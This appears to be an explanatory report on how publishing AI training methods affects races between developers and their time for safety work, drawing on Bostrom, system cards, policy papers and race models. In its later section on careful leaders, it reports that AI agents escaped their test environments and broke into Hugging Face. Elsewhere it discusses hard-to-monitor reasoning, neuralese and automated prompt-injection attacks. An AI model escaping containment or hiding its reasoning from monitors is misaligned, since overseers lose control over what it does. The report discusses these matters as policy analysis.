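# How publishing AI training methods affects races between developers and their room for safety work

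## What AI developers disclose, and why it matters in a race

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compete to be first with more capable systems. Much of what separates them is knowledge of how to train a model, including which data and algorithms to use, in what order and for how long. AI researchers routinely published this knowledge for most of the 2010s, but the leading companies now publish little of it. People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI disagree about whether this change is good, because they disagree about whether publishing training methods leaves developers with more or less time for safety work.

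A company that discovers how to train an equally good model with half the computing power can publish the method or keep it secret. If it publishes, competitors may be using the method within months. Secrecy lets the company keep the saving to itself, and it might use that to release sooner or to test for longer before release. But competitors will notice that its models have improved, won't know why, and may overestimate its lead. If they respond by cutting their own testing, the secrecy that gave the company extra time will also have made its competitors less cautious.

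In this report, a race is a competition in which finishing first brings a reward and caution slows developers down. The lead is the time the second developer needs to reach the first developer's present capability. The safety margin is the lead minus the delay that adequate safety work would cause. A developer that is nine months ahead and needs six months for safety work has a margin of three months, so it can do all the work and still finish first. If it publishes a method that saves its closest rival four months, its lead drops to five months and its margin to minus one. If it then does all the safety work, a rival that skips that work can finish first.

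This sum is hard to work out in practice because developers can only estimate how far behind their rivals are, and there is no agreed figure for how much safety work is adequate. Publishing a method also does not always shorten the lead, since a rival gains little from reading about a method it already knows or lacks the chips to use.

### What there is to disclose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that a developer can be open in several ways, and to different degrees in each. Even the most open laboratory of the time could have gone further, for instance by installing permanent webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow its research conversations. The distinction matters because each kind of openness gives competitors something different.

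Openness about methods means publishing algorithms, training recipes and source code, so that others can build comparable systems. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design that most language models have used since, and OpenAI built its GPT series on it. A rival that reads such a paper gets the result of a long search without repeating the failed attempts. It still needs computing power and data, which Bostrom expected to become the main source of differences in performance if everyone had the same algorithms.

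Weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. A developer that releases them lets anyone with enough hardware run and modify the model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship model in November 2026. Its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers all 2.8 trillion parameters for download under the company's own licence. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on November 5. A rival that downloads open weights gets a finished system without paying to train one, but does not necessarily learn how it was trained. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that open models differ widely in how much data, code and documentation comes with them, and that replicating a model typically requires nearly all of its components and knowledge of how it was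 developed. The developer also cannot recall copies of the weights after releasing them.

Developers' data disclosures range from a list of sources to the full training set. OpenAI lists Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, among the training data for its GPT-6 Astra model. This hardly helps a rival, because anyone can download Common Crawl. The filtered and cleaned version would help much more, because the rival would not have to decide what to remove.

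Openness about capabilities means disclosing what a system can do and how fast it is improving, without saying how it was built. In a typical example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces that the company's new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A competitor learns from this that such performance is possible and roughly how far behind it is, but not how to catch up.

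Safety techniques are methods too, but their purpose is to make a system controllable or hard to misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report that the company published alongside the model, describes training Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that tries to slip the model malicious instructions. On one set of attacks, which hid the instructions in material from third parties, the share that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. A rival that copies the idea can reach a given standard of safety sooner. In the terms above, the rival shortens the delay and so widens its margin, whatever happens to the lead.

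Plans and governance cover what a developer intends to do and who can stop it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 summarizes the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it to testing its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the findings. Competitors can use such a policy to predict when the company would hold back, and could respond by either holding back too or overtaking it.

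In practice, information spreads beyond the categories a developer chooses to disclose. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also study its architecture, and Bostrom considered the movement of staff and interns between companies an important way for ideas to spread. Not publishing a method therefore delays its spread more often than it prevents it.

### From routine publication to the GPT-4 report

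When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the source code. All four companies had also released machine learning platforms under open-source licences. OpenAI, then new, had made openness part of its brand. Companies whose work was closer to products tended to be more secretive.

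Much of this openness was in the companies' own interest. Researchers preferred employers who let them publish, because publications build a reputation. Bostrom thought this motive was strongest among the most talented young people, who had the most to gain from showing what they could do. A company that wanted to hire them had a reason to allow publication even if it didn't care about scientific progress. A company that could attract talent in other ways, or that had more to lose if competitors copied its work, would have less reason to allow it.

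OpenAI departed from the norm in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on a given subject. It published a paper on the model but released only a small version, saying it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It mainly withheld the weights, and competitors could still read in the paper how the approach worked. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and put out the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, that November.

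OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, included test results and a long account of the company's safety work, but left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing power, the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of such models. It had explained the method behind GPT-2 while withholding the model for a few months, but it sold access to GPT-4 and set no date for releasing the method.

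Meta and several Chinese companies instead released the weights of strong models, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training recipe along with the weights of its reasoning model R1. But disclosure across the industry seems to have shrunk. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025.

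That fall may partly reflect changes to the index, because for 2025 the team rewrote the indicators, added companies it had not scored before, and had to gather the information itself for six companies, which it had not needed to do the year before. Cases in which a company stopped disclosing something are stronger evidence. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, published the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The index also covers much more than training methods. Only three of its 100 indicators concern the training methods themselves (the stages of training, the objective of each stage, and access to the code), while others concern such matters as usage policies and water consumption, so a company could publish an excellent engineering paper and still score badly.

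With that caution, two findings bear directly on races. First, the subjects on which companies disclosed least included training data and training compute, both of which a competitor would very much like to know about. Second, releasing weights did not go together with explaining how they were produced. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues count among the most influential open developers, averaged 30 points. The group averages imply that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose leading models were mostly closed, averaged roughly 40.

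### What developers publish in late 2026

The system cards of 2026 are long but contain very little about training. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) has more than 200 pages, and its section on training data and process takes up less than one. Anthropic writes there that the model learned from a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models. The company also says that it removed duplicates and filtered the data, and that later training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a public document on how the model should behave. The section doesn't give the parameter count, the architecture, the computing power used or any algorithm that a competitor could copy. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* had listed the same gaps for the previous versions in June. The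 next version came out in November, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in this part of its card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI does much the same. Its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra covers data and training in a few general sentences: the datasets were diverse, the company filtered them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) taught the model to reason before it answers. Competitors already knew this. The safety sections are far more specific. They describe how the company encrypts intermediate versions of the model and how a monitoring system alerts staff who can halt a task. They also report unwelcome results, including that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

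Under the European Union's AI Act, developers publish a summary of their training content on a standard form, which adds a little to what they disclose. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). This is the highest box on the form, so a developer that used ten times as much text would tick the same one. The most useful detail for a competitor may be that OpenAI generated training data with its own earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, though the summary does not explain how. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, completed in July, uses the same kind of form. The form covers where data comes from, which matters to copyright holders and to people whose personal information is in the data, but it does not cover the training recipe.

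In June 2026 Anthropic went beyond withholding documents and announced that it had limited Claude's usefulness for advising people on how to train models. The passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* covers requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Examples include help with pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, or the design of specialized chips. Anthropic's reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. Two days later it revised the description, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5. So a leading developer now treats its model's answers, as well as its papers, as a possible way for methods to reach competitors.

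Developers that release their model weights can still withhold much of how they trained the model, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company introduced the model in October with its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, which Andreas Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes as a launch post rather than a technical report. Moonshot disclosed that it had used substantially more computing power for reinforcement learning than before, had run it jointly across hundreds of kinds of task, and had reworked its software so that extra computing power kept producing gains. A competitor could learn from this which approaches to try, but not how to carry them out. Moonshot was more forthcoming about safety, giving what Maier calls a frank account of how it measured and then reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). Anyone can now run Kimi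 K3.1 Pro, but training an equally capable model from the launch post would be much harder.

### The two sides

Some argue that publishing methods narrows a careful developer's lead, leaving it no room to slow down for safety work. Bostrom gave the best-known early statement of this view. On this view, developers' present silence about training is a safeguard, whatever the commercial motives for it. Others argue that secrecy creates fear, hides progress and gives rivals reasons to rush, so a lead protected by silence may allow less caution than it appears to. They want developers to share methods, or at least enough knowledge that nobody has to prepare for the worst.

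## The case for withholding methods to protect a careful leader

Bostrom argues that if developers share their algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can build systems close to the best. In slides for a January 2017 talk, Bostrom (2017) suggested that the leader might be a couple of years ahead of its nearest follower if developers shared little, a few months ahead if they shared a lot, and level with it if they shared everything. The slides have question marks after the first two figures.

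A close race would matter less if developers could finish their safety work in advance. Bostrom worried that they could not, because some safeguards might depend on the details of the AI system they were meant to control. Developers could not design or test such safeguards until the rest of the system was nearly complete. The leader would then have to stop making its system more capable to do this work, while its rivals continued to improve theirs.

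In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives a reason to think that late safety work matters. Amodei sees little sense in the 2023 calls to slow down, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world. Studying them for these dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show how such systems go wrong, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a month of safety work on frontier models is worth more than a month several years earlier, and a lead is one way for a developer to gain that time.

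### Pausing, or accepting a weaker system

Bostrom's example is a safeguard that takes six months to design, install and test. A developer nine months ahead has time for this. If it publishes a method that saves its closest rival four months, its lead falls to five months, and it must leave out a month of that work or risk losing first place.

The same publication would make no such difference to a developer two years ahead, which would still have twenty months, or to one only four months ahead, which could not have finished the work anyway. With these figures, publishing affects whether the developer can finish the work only when its lead is between six and ten months.

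That calculation treats safety work as all or nothing, which is probably too strict. If each month of testing uncovers more faults, a developer with a four-month lead can at least run the most important tests, but it would lose the time for even those if it published the method.

The leader's other option is to keep going with a safer but weaker system. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and another whose developer has deliberately limited its abilities. Suppose the leader and its rival normally advance at the same speed, and safety measures slow the leader to half speed. The rival then gains half a month every month, so a six-month lead lasts twelve months. If publishing a method has cut the lead to two months, the rival catches up in four.

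A lead of L months lasts L/(1 − s) months, where s is the leader's speed as a fraction of its rival's. If the leader's progress slowed a hundredfold along with its AI, a six-month lead would last six months and about two days, barely longer than if the leader had stopped completely.

In Bostrom's account, a leader handicapped by safety measures might use the twelve months to find measures that reduce performance less, or to reach an agreement that stops others from launching faster and less safe systems. If it does neither in that time, it must drop the safety measures or fall behind.

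### The number of contenders

A leader that slows down depends on the restraint of every developer close enough to overtake it. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of being reckless, meaning it would go ahead without adequate safeguards. With three contenders, the chance that all are careful is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that at least one is reckless. With ten contenders, that chance rises to 65%. For it to fall back to 27%, each of the ten would have to be only about 3% likely to be reckless.

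Bostrom also expected a larger group of developers to find it harder to agree on restraint. Three developers form three pairs that have to trust each other, and ten form 45. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) likewise found in a formal model that extra teams can increase the danger.

The 65% figure depends on the contenders being independent, and real developers are not. They hire from one another, face some of the same laws and watch what the others get away with. If all ten shared exactly the same attitude, the chance of recklessness would be 10%, the same as for a single contender. Publication also creates a contender only where a developer has the chips to use the published methods. A university group with the full recipe for a leading model still could not train one. Publishing methods therefore probably adds fewer contenders than the simple calculation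 suggests, and most of them would be companies that are already large.

### The United States and China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied similar reasoning to rivalry between countries in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected American companies' unpublished algorithms to become worth as much as a tenfold to hundredfold increase in computing power. By comparison, US export controls on chips had raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold. He argued that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe, while a lead of one to two months would leave "no room at all to get safety right".

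Aschenbrenner was mainly worried about theft, since the leading companies had already stopped publishing. But rivals can use published methods too, and he treated the years of open publication as a warning. Researchers had published the basic recipe for language models and many of the refinements. As a result, he argued, several companies had fairly good models, which differed mostly in how much money the companies had raised and how many chips they had bought. This is close to what Bostrom had predicted.

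Aschenbrenner expected American companies, which had stopped publishing their methods, to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, but so far they are not. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, put the best American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The China researcher Kyle Chan gave Congress much the same estimate in April. No one can know how short the lead would be if American companies had kept publishing, and Aschenbrenner could reply that their secrets leaked. Still, three years of near-silence about training methods have not produced the long lead that the argument depends on.

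The Anthropic paper probably makes the strongest recent case for such a lead. Anthropic argues that if Chinese developers are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments may put off safety rules for fear of falling behind. Bostrom focused on what a developer had room to do voluntarily, and Anthropic adds that a close race can also weaken the rules that would apply to everyone.

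Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, enough for Bostrom's six months of work. But that lead would come mainly from restricting chips and preventing Chinese companies from copying American models, so Anthropic's argument supports protecting a lead more than it supports withholding papers. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from restrictions on its competitors. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the newsletter ChinAI accused the company of unfounded confidence in its views on China.

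*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis published by the research organization Forethought, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if other countries can take it overnight by copying models, weights or algorithms. On this view, a country should secure its methods before using its lead to slow AI development, and slowing down would also give companies time to improve their security.

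Yet Parrack thinks America's few months of extra research matter less than its chips. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast once the two have equally capable models.

This greatly changes the calculation for a leader slowed by safety measures. If the measures halved its speed, it would still move at 95% of its rival's speed, and a six-month lead would last ten years. A complete pause would use up the same lead in six months, however many chips the leader had. So if Parrack's estimate is roughly right, chips do far more than secrecy to let an American company accept a weaker system. Secrecy matters more for a full pause and for competition with equally well-equipped companies, which are mostly other American companies that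 could use a published method immediately.

Even a 24-month lead may be too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an international agreement instead. If China refused, Lifland thinks the United States should go as slowly as it could without losing. Keeping methods secret could not provide the many years needed, but without an agreement, each month of lead would still allow about a month of delay.

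### Whether withholding methods preserves the lead

Rivals can discover a secret method for themselves. Bostrom offered a model of discovery that helps to show when secrecy works, though he called it too simple to be realistic. Suppose that an AI system needs k key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. A team of n researchers then finds a given idea within y years with probability 1 − e^(−rny), and finds all k ideas in that time with probability (1 − e^(−rny))^k.

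A rival with 100 researchers, each with a 1% chance per year of finding a particular idea, has a 63% chance of finding that idea within a year, but only a 10% chance of finding all five ideas it needs. If the leader publishes four of the five, the rival's chance of having the full set within a year rises to 63%. Keeping many ideas secret can therefore delay a rival much longer than keeping only one secret, which gains the leader little time. This model probably overstates the protection, because one discovery often leads to the next.

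China also has the people to make such discoveries. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the US Senate in December 2025 that of the three resources he considered critical (energy, talent and chips), China meaningfully lagged only in chips (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic answers in *2028* that researchers also need chips to find better algorithms, because they have to run experiments. A country with fewer chips would rediscover secret methods more slowly, even if its researchers were just as good.

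People can also leak methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that useful knowledge about training is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and that a brief chat or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. RAND identified 44 ways to attack this knowledge and considers it far harder to contain than model weights, which a company can keep in one place. Aschenbrenner was more hopeful, since perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough. Some trading firms keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

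Declining to publish takes no research time, but guarding against spies does. Aschenbrenner thought a 10% slowdown was worth accepting. At that rate, six months of safety work would take about 6.7 months and still fit within a nine-month lead. But the LessWrong post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that security strong enough to stop a determined government would slow safety research a lot. If such security doubled the time to twelve months, the leader would be three months short, compared with one month short if it had published the method and skipped the extra security.

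Distillation is a harder problem for secrecy, because the training data comes from the leader's own product. A developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only access to the stronger model, not papers, weights or former employees.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. OpenAI and Google also condemned the practice. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

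Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) notes that Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. It also shows how little agreement there is about distillation's effect. An unnamed American official said Washington saw it as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The 16 million exchanges don't settle this, since they show that somebody thought the answers worth collecting but not how much training on them improved a model.

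If the American official is right, withholding methods has protected much less of the lead than companies might have hoped. But distillation works only on a model that rivals can query. If a leader paused with a stronger, unreleased model, rivals would have to find their own way to match it. Withholding methods would then still slow them down, even if distillation had already let them match the leader's public models.

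Toner (2026), a policy researcher at CSET, told the Senate that Chinese companies could acquire American methods through hacking and insiders as well as distillation. Some countermeasures could backfire by making American companies less competitive or drawing resources away from other threats. Toner also warned that companies must not use intellectual property protection as an excuse to withhold information from governments. A company can keep a method secret from its rivals and still tell officials what they need to know.

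### Whether the leader is the careful one

Bostrom's argument gives a careful leader a reason to withhold its methods, but if every company withholds them, whichever company is ahead gets the protection, careful or not. Companies are also poor judges of their own caution. Bostrom expected most groups to think of themselves as exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded, whether or not they were, and saw that this belief could help them rationalize what they wanted to do anyway.

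Recent incidents give outsiders reason for doubt. Parrack recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. Amodei acknowledges less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic.

If the leader is reckless, secrecy protects no safety work, because the leader would not use its lead to do more. But publication might not put a careful company in front. A careful company that used the published methods to catch up, then spent six months on safety work, would fall behind again unless it had enough chips to build its own lead. Secrecy is therefore less valuable if the leader may be reckless, but publication would not necessarily be safer.

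In *The Race to What?*, the blogger Bauschard (2026) raises a different doubt about Amodei's case for American leadership. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh a country's industry, energy and alliances, the leading country may no longer control it. A lead gives developers time to solve that problem, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

Amodei also acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can do more to pull others towards responsible practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Calculations of a leader's margin leave out this effect because they treat the speed of the race as fixed. If a careful company's efforts to stay ahead bring dangerous systems forward by a year, a nine-month lead does not make up for the lost time.

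## The case for publishing methods to reduce fear and rivalry

A leading developer needs its lead only because its rivals are in a hurry. People who favour openness ask why rivals hurry, and whether the leader could slow them by sharing what it knows. Some of their arguments support publishing training methods, but others support only telling people what AI systems can do.

### Rivals who expect a share

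A developer that would lose everything by finishing second has a strong reason to skip safety tests. Bostrom thought openness could weaken this motive. If developers and their backers expected to share fully in the benefits of AI even after losing the race, they would have less reason to put speed before safety and could cooperate more easily. In race models, this corresponds to a fall in enmity. Openness today could create that expectation if it became a norm among researchers, or if developers made commitments that were hard to back out of.

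But published methods are only part of what a losing developer would want, since it might still lack the chips to use them. Bostrom also suggested that competitors could own shares in one another or set up joint research ventures. Either arrangement would give the loser a stake without anyone having to publish a training method.

The AI Futures Project makes a bolder case for publication. Its AI 2040 plan, which Axios's *First look* (2026) reported in July, would delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier development. The group's *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026) recommends that they make almost all AI research public as it happens, including code, experiments and algorithms.

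Model weights, which are easier to contain than algorithms, would stay inside guarded data centres. The plan caps the data leaving a research site at about one megabyte per second. Copying out a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro at that rate would take more than a month, assuming one byte per parameter.

If everyone could read every algorithm, companies would have less reason to race to find better ones. The AI Futures Project gives the example of "neuralese", where a model reasons in internal numbers instead of text that people can read. Many researchers agree that readable reasoning helps safety, but each company has a reason to explore neuralese because a competitor might develop it first. If all research were visible, a company would know that no competitor was seriously pursuing it. The company would also gain little from developing neuralese itself, since it would give up readable reasoning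 for an advantage that competitors could copy at once.

This argument supports openness about methods in particular, because a company could announce everything its models can do without revealing that it had started work on neuralese. But the argument probably overstates how quickly a company would lose its advantage by publishing. Bostrom pointed out that copying an idea takes time and effort, so whoever has it first gets a brief monopoly even if the idea is free to use. If a company would have an idea to itself for twelve months by keeping it secret and for three months after publishing it, publishing still leaves the company a quarter of the reward. Some progress also comes from large datasets, which spread less easily than ideas, so companies might race for better data instead.

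Rivals may also not believe a promise of openness. Bostrom noted that a project could publish while AI was weak and stop when it became dangerous, which would avoid most of the harm to a careful leader's lead. But a developer that keeps this option has not committed itself to sharing anything. OpenAI once made openness part of its brand, then withheld the training method behind GPT-4. A competitor that remembers this has little reason to slow down now in the hope of learning a rival's methods later.

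The AI Futures Project would solve this problem with a treaty that has American and Chinese auditors monitor the data centres. That might make the promise believable, but a single company that published its methods today would get no such assurance about its competitors.

### What rivals imagine

A developer that cannot see a rival's progress has to estimate it, and it may be safer to overestimate. Suppose a leader needs six months for safety work and thinks its rival is between three and eleven months behind. If it plans for the worst case, it will allow only three months and cut half the work. If the rival then shows that it is nine months behind, the leader can finish all the work with three months to spare. Fear of a German atomic bomb had a similar effect on Allied physicists in the Second World War.

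Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for early work on nanotechnology, writes in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) that a government cannot be sure what its adversary has invented or stolen, or what the adversary knows about its own systems. In 2023, for example, investigators discovered Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. Drexler fears that a state that believes it is losing an AI race, rightly or wrongly, could take extreme measures, such as setting off a nuclear weapon at high altitude to destroy data centres with an electromagnetic pulse.

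Drexler wants states to verify what each other's systems can do without exposing how the systems work. He does not propose that they publish their methods, and he does not claim that states usually overestimate their rivals. He also thinks some uncertainty is useful, because a state that can't be confident of winning has a reason to cooperate. If openness made it obvious who would win, the loser might become more dangerous.

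Disclosure could therefore either ease a race or intensify it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, cite earlier models in which a developer that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability, and others in which a developer that learns it is far behind gives up, which lowers the risk. But if disclosure showed that the rival in the example above was only three months behind, it would confirm the leader's worst guess.

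Either way, the leader learns what it needs from a demonstration of the rival's capabilities. If it also published its own methods, it might reassure the rival, but it could lose some of the nine-month lead it had just discovered. So fear alone is a better reason to disclose capabilities than methods, except when the fear is about a particular line of research, such as neuralese.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who works at the AI Futures Project, used to oppose openness because he expected it to cause an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he says he changed his mind because he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not a company announces its progress. He also expects the Chinese government to learn of that progress even if the company hides it, much as Soviet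 spies learned of the Manhattan Project while its leaders were hiding it from Congress.

If Kokotajlo is right, announcing capabilities does little harm. But it also does little to calm anyone, since rivals already moving as fast as they can will not slow down because they are better informed. His case for openness rests instead mostly on who gets to check a developer's work.

### Outside scrutiny

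Kokotajlo expects the first company that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) to keep it secret for some months. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. While it was secret, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of the first group's concerns to take seriously.

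Kokotajlo would have companies publish their best internal test results once their systems passed certain thresholds. They would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, and publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that their work is not endangering the public. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. None of it requires a company to publish a training recipe, and he did not want terrorists to have the weights.

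Publishing methods lets outsiders help make AI safer, but it also lets them help make it more powerful. Bostrom thought that at first glance these effects cancel out, but he gave two reasons to expect outsiders to help more with safety. First, developers get less objective feedback on whether a system is safe than on whether it works, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety, and outside scrutiny is more useful there. Second, outsiders who do not profit from a system may be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone. Bostrom added that the second reason could favor secrecy for an unusually conscientious developer, because outsiders might care less about safety than its own staff.

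In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, defends publishing evaluations of what AI agents can do and where they fail. He argues that developers who underestimate their systems will take too few precautions, and that governments respond to evidence of dangerous capabilities. He adds that people who build language models already have a good sense of these abilities and failures, so publishing the information mostly helps everyone else. As a "wild guess", he puts the benefits at five to ten times the harm from speeding up AI.

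Christiano would also accept releasing small improvements in agent design when they are hard to separate from the test results. He thought agents that solve problems in steps people can read were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. In the comments on the post, one critic agreed with sharing information about capabilities but expected developers to train agents end to end, which would make them hard to audit. Another commenter supported publishing evaluations but wanted great care with anything that might leak capability secrets. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which gives the critic some support but doesn't affect Christiano's main argument for publishing evaluations.

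Outsiders can learn a lot by testing a model, but some questions are hard to answer without knowing how the developer trained it. An employee of METR, which evaluates frontier models, describes this difficulty in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to plan its argument in advance and ask only questions with an obvious connection to that risk. It could ask whether models reasoned in neuralese, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said theirs did not, but it could not ask the companies to describe their training in detail. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

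The companies could also redact what they had shared, so for months only a small group at METR could discuss all of it. Once the group could talk to more of its peers, they raised many points it had not considered. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* reports a similar problem among academics, who often cannot interpret an experiment because they lack information about the model's architecture or training. It also reports that many current evaluations require only querying a model.

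These experiences are good evidence that secrecy about methods weakens outside scrutiny. They support publication less strongly, because a company could show its methods to auditors but not to competitors. The METR employee would prefer full openness but expects to settle for auditing, because full openness would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead over China.

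The AI Futures Project objects that closed audits require governments to pick the right experts, and that the best-informed people still work for the companies being regulated. Public research would let anyone find a mistake in a safety case. But openness would also let more progress in algorithms leak. The group very roughly estimates that 67% would leak under full openness, 47% if researchers and auditors worked behind a security barrier but could leave, and 14% if they could neither leave nor send information out.

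On these figures, publication gives up less secrecy than it seems to, because ordinary auditing would already leak almost half. The leaks would help covert projects, but the group worries more about bad regulation. In a July 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo named full research transparency as the plan's second principle, which goes much further than his 2025 position. But the first principle is to buy time, and the plan's main defence against leaks is to prevent companies from discovering so many new algorithms. Without an agreement to limit those discoveries, publication would give outsiders more to build with as well as more to inspect.

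### Several systems that check one another

Publishing methods could also lead to several AI systems of similar ability instead of one that is far ahead. If one system escaped its developer's control, the others might contain it. Bostrom quotes a related argument that Elon Musk made for founding OpenAI, though Musk was worried about people misusing AI and wanted to prevent a small group from having all the power. For either purpose, developers would have to go beyond test results and share enough about their methods for others to build comparable systems.

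Containment would work best if the systems failed independently. If three systems each had an independent 10% chance of escaping control, all three would fail only 0.1% of the time. But developers that use the same published code may copy the same flaw. Suppose half of each system's 10% risk came from a flaw in the shared code. The chance that all three failed would then be about 5%, fifty times higher, and adding more systems built from the same code would hardly reduce it.

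Bostrom did not test his argument about shared flaws, and nobody knows how much of the risk would be shared. Developers could use the same algorithm with different data and safety training, which might be enough to make their systems fail differently. Even so, the argument for a balance among systems depends on their being different, and publishing methods tends to make them more alike.

A variety of AI systems might not protect people. Bostrom noted that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. Systems can also go wrong together by reacting to one another, as trading algorithms did in the "flash crash" of 2010. Even if variety did help, a single developer might be better placed to build several AIs and keep them evenly matched. A lasting balance would probably also need a government strong enough to enforce laws against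 all of them.

### A pact that trades knowledge for restraint

Everyone can read a published method, including developers that promise nothing in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a more selective kind of sharing, in which a leading state gives some of its discoveries to a laggard, and the laggard stops trying to build the most dangerous technology.

In the model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for research. Research may produce an ordinary AI discovery, which is useful straight away, or an accident that harms both states. Each ordinary discovery has some chance of being the last one needed for transformative AI, an advance so large that it ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later period, and the loser suffers harm.

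The two states can keep racing until one wins, or they can agree to a pact under which only the leader does research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share, the pact ends for good.

A leader that shares discoveries gives up some income. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. If the leader has made five discoveries and the laggard has three of them, the leader earns 3.15 per period and the laggard 1.35. If the leader then makes a sixth, its income rises to 3.60 if it shares an older one, or to 4.05 if it shares nothing.

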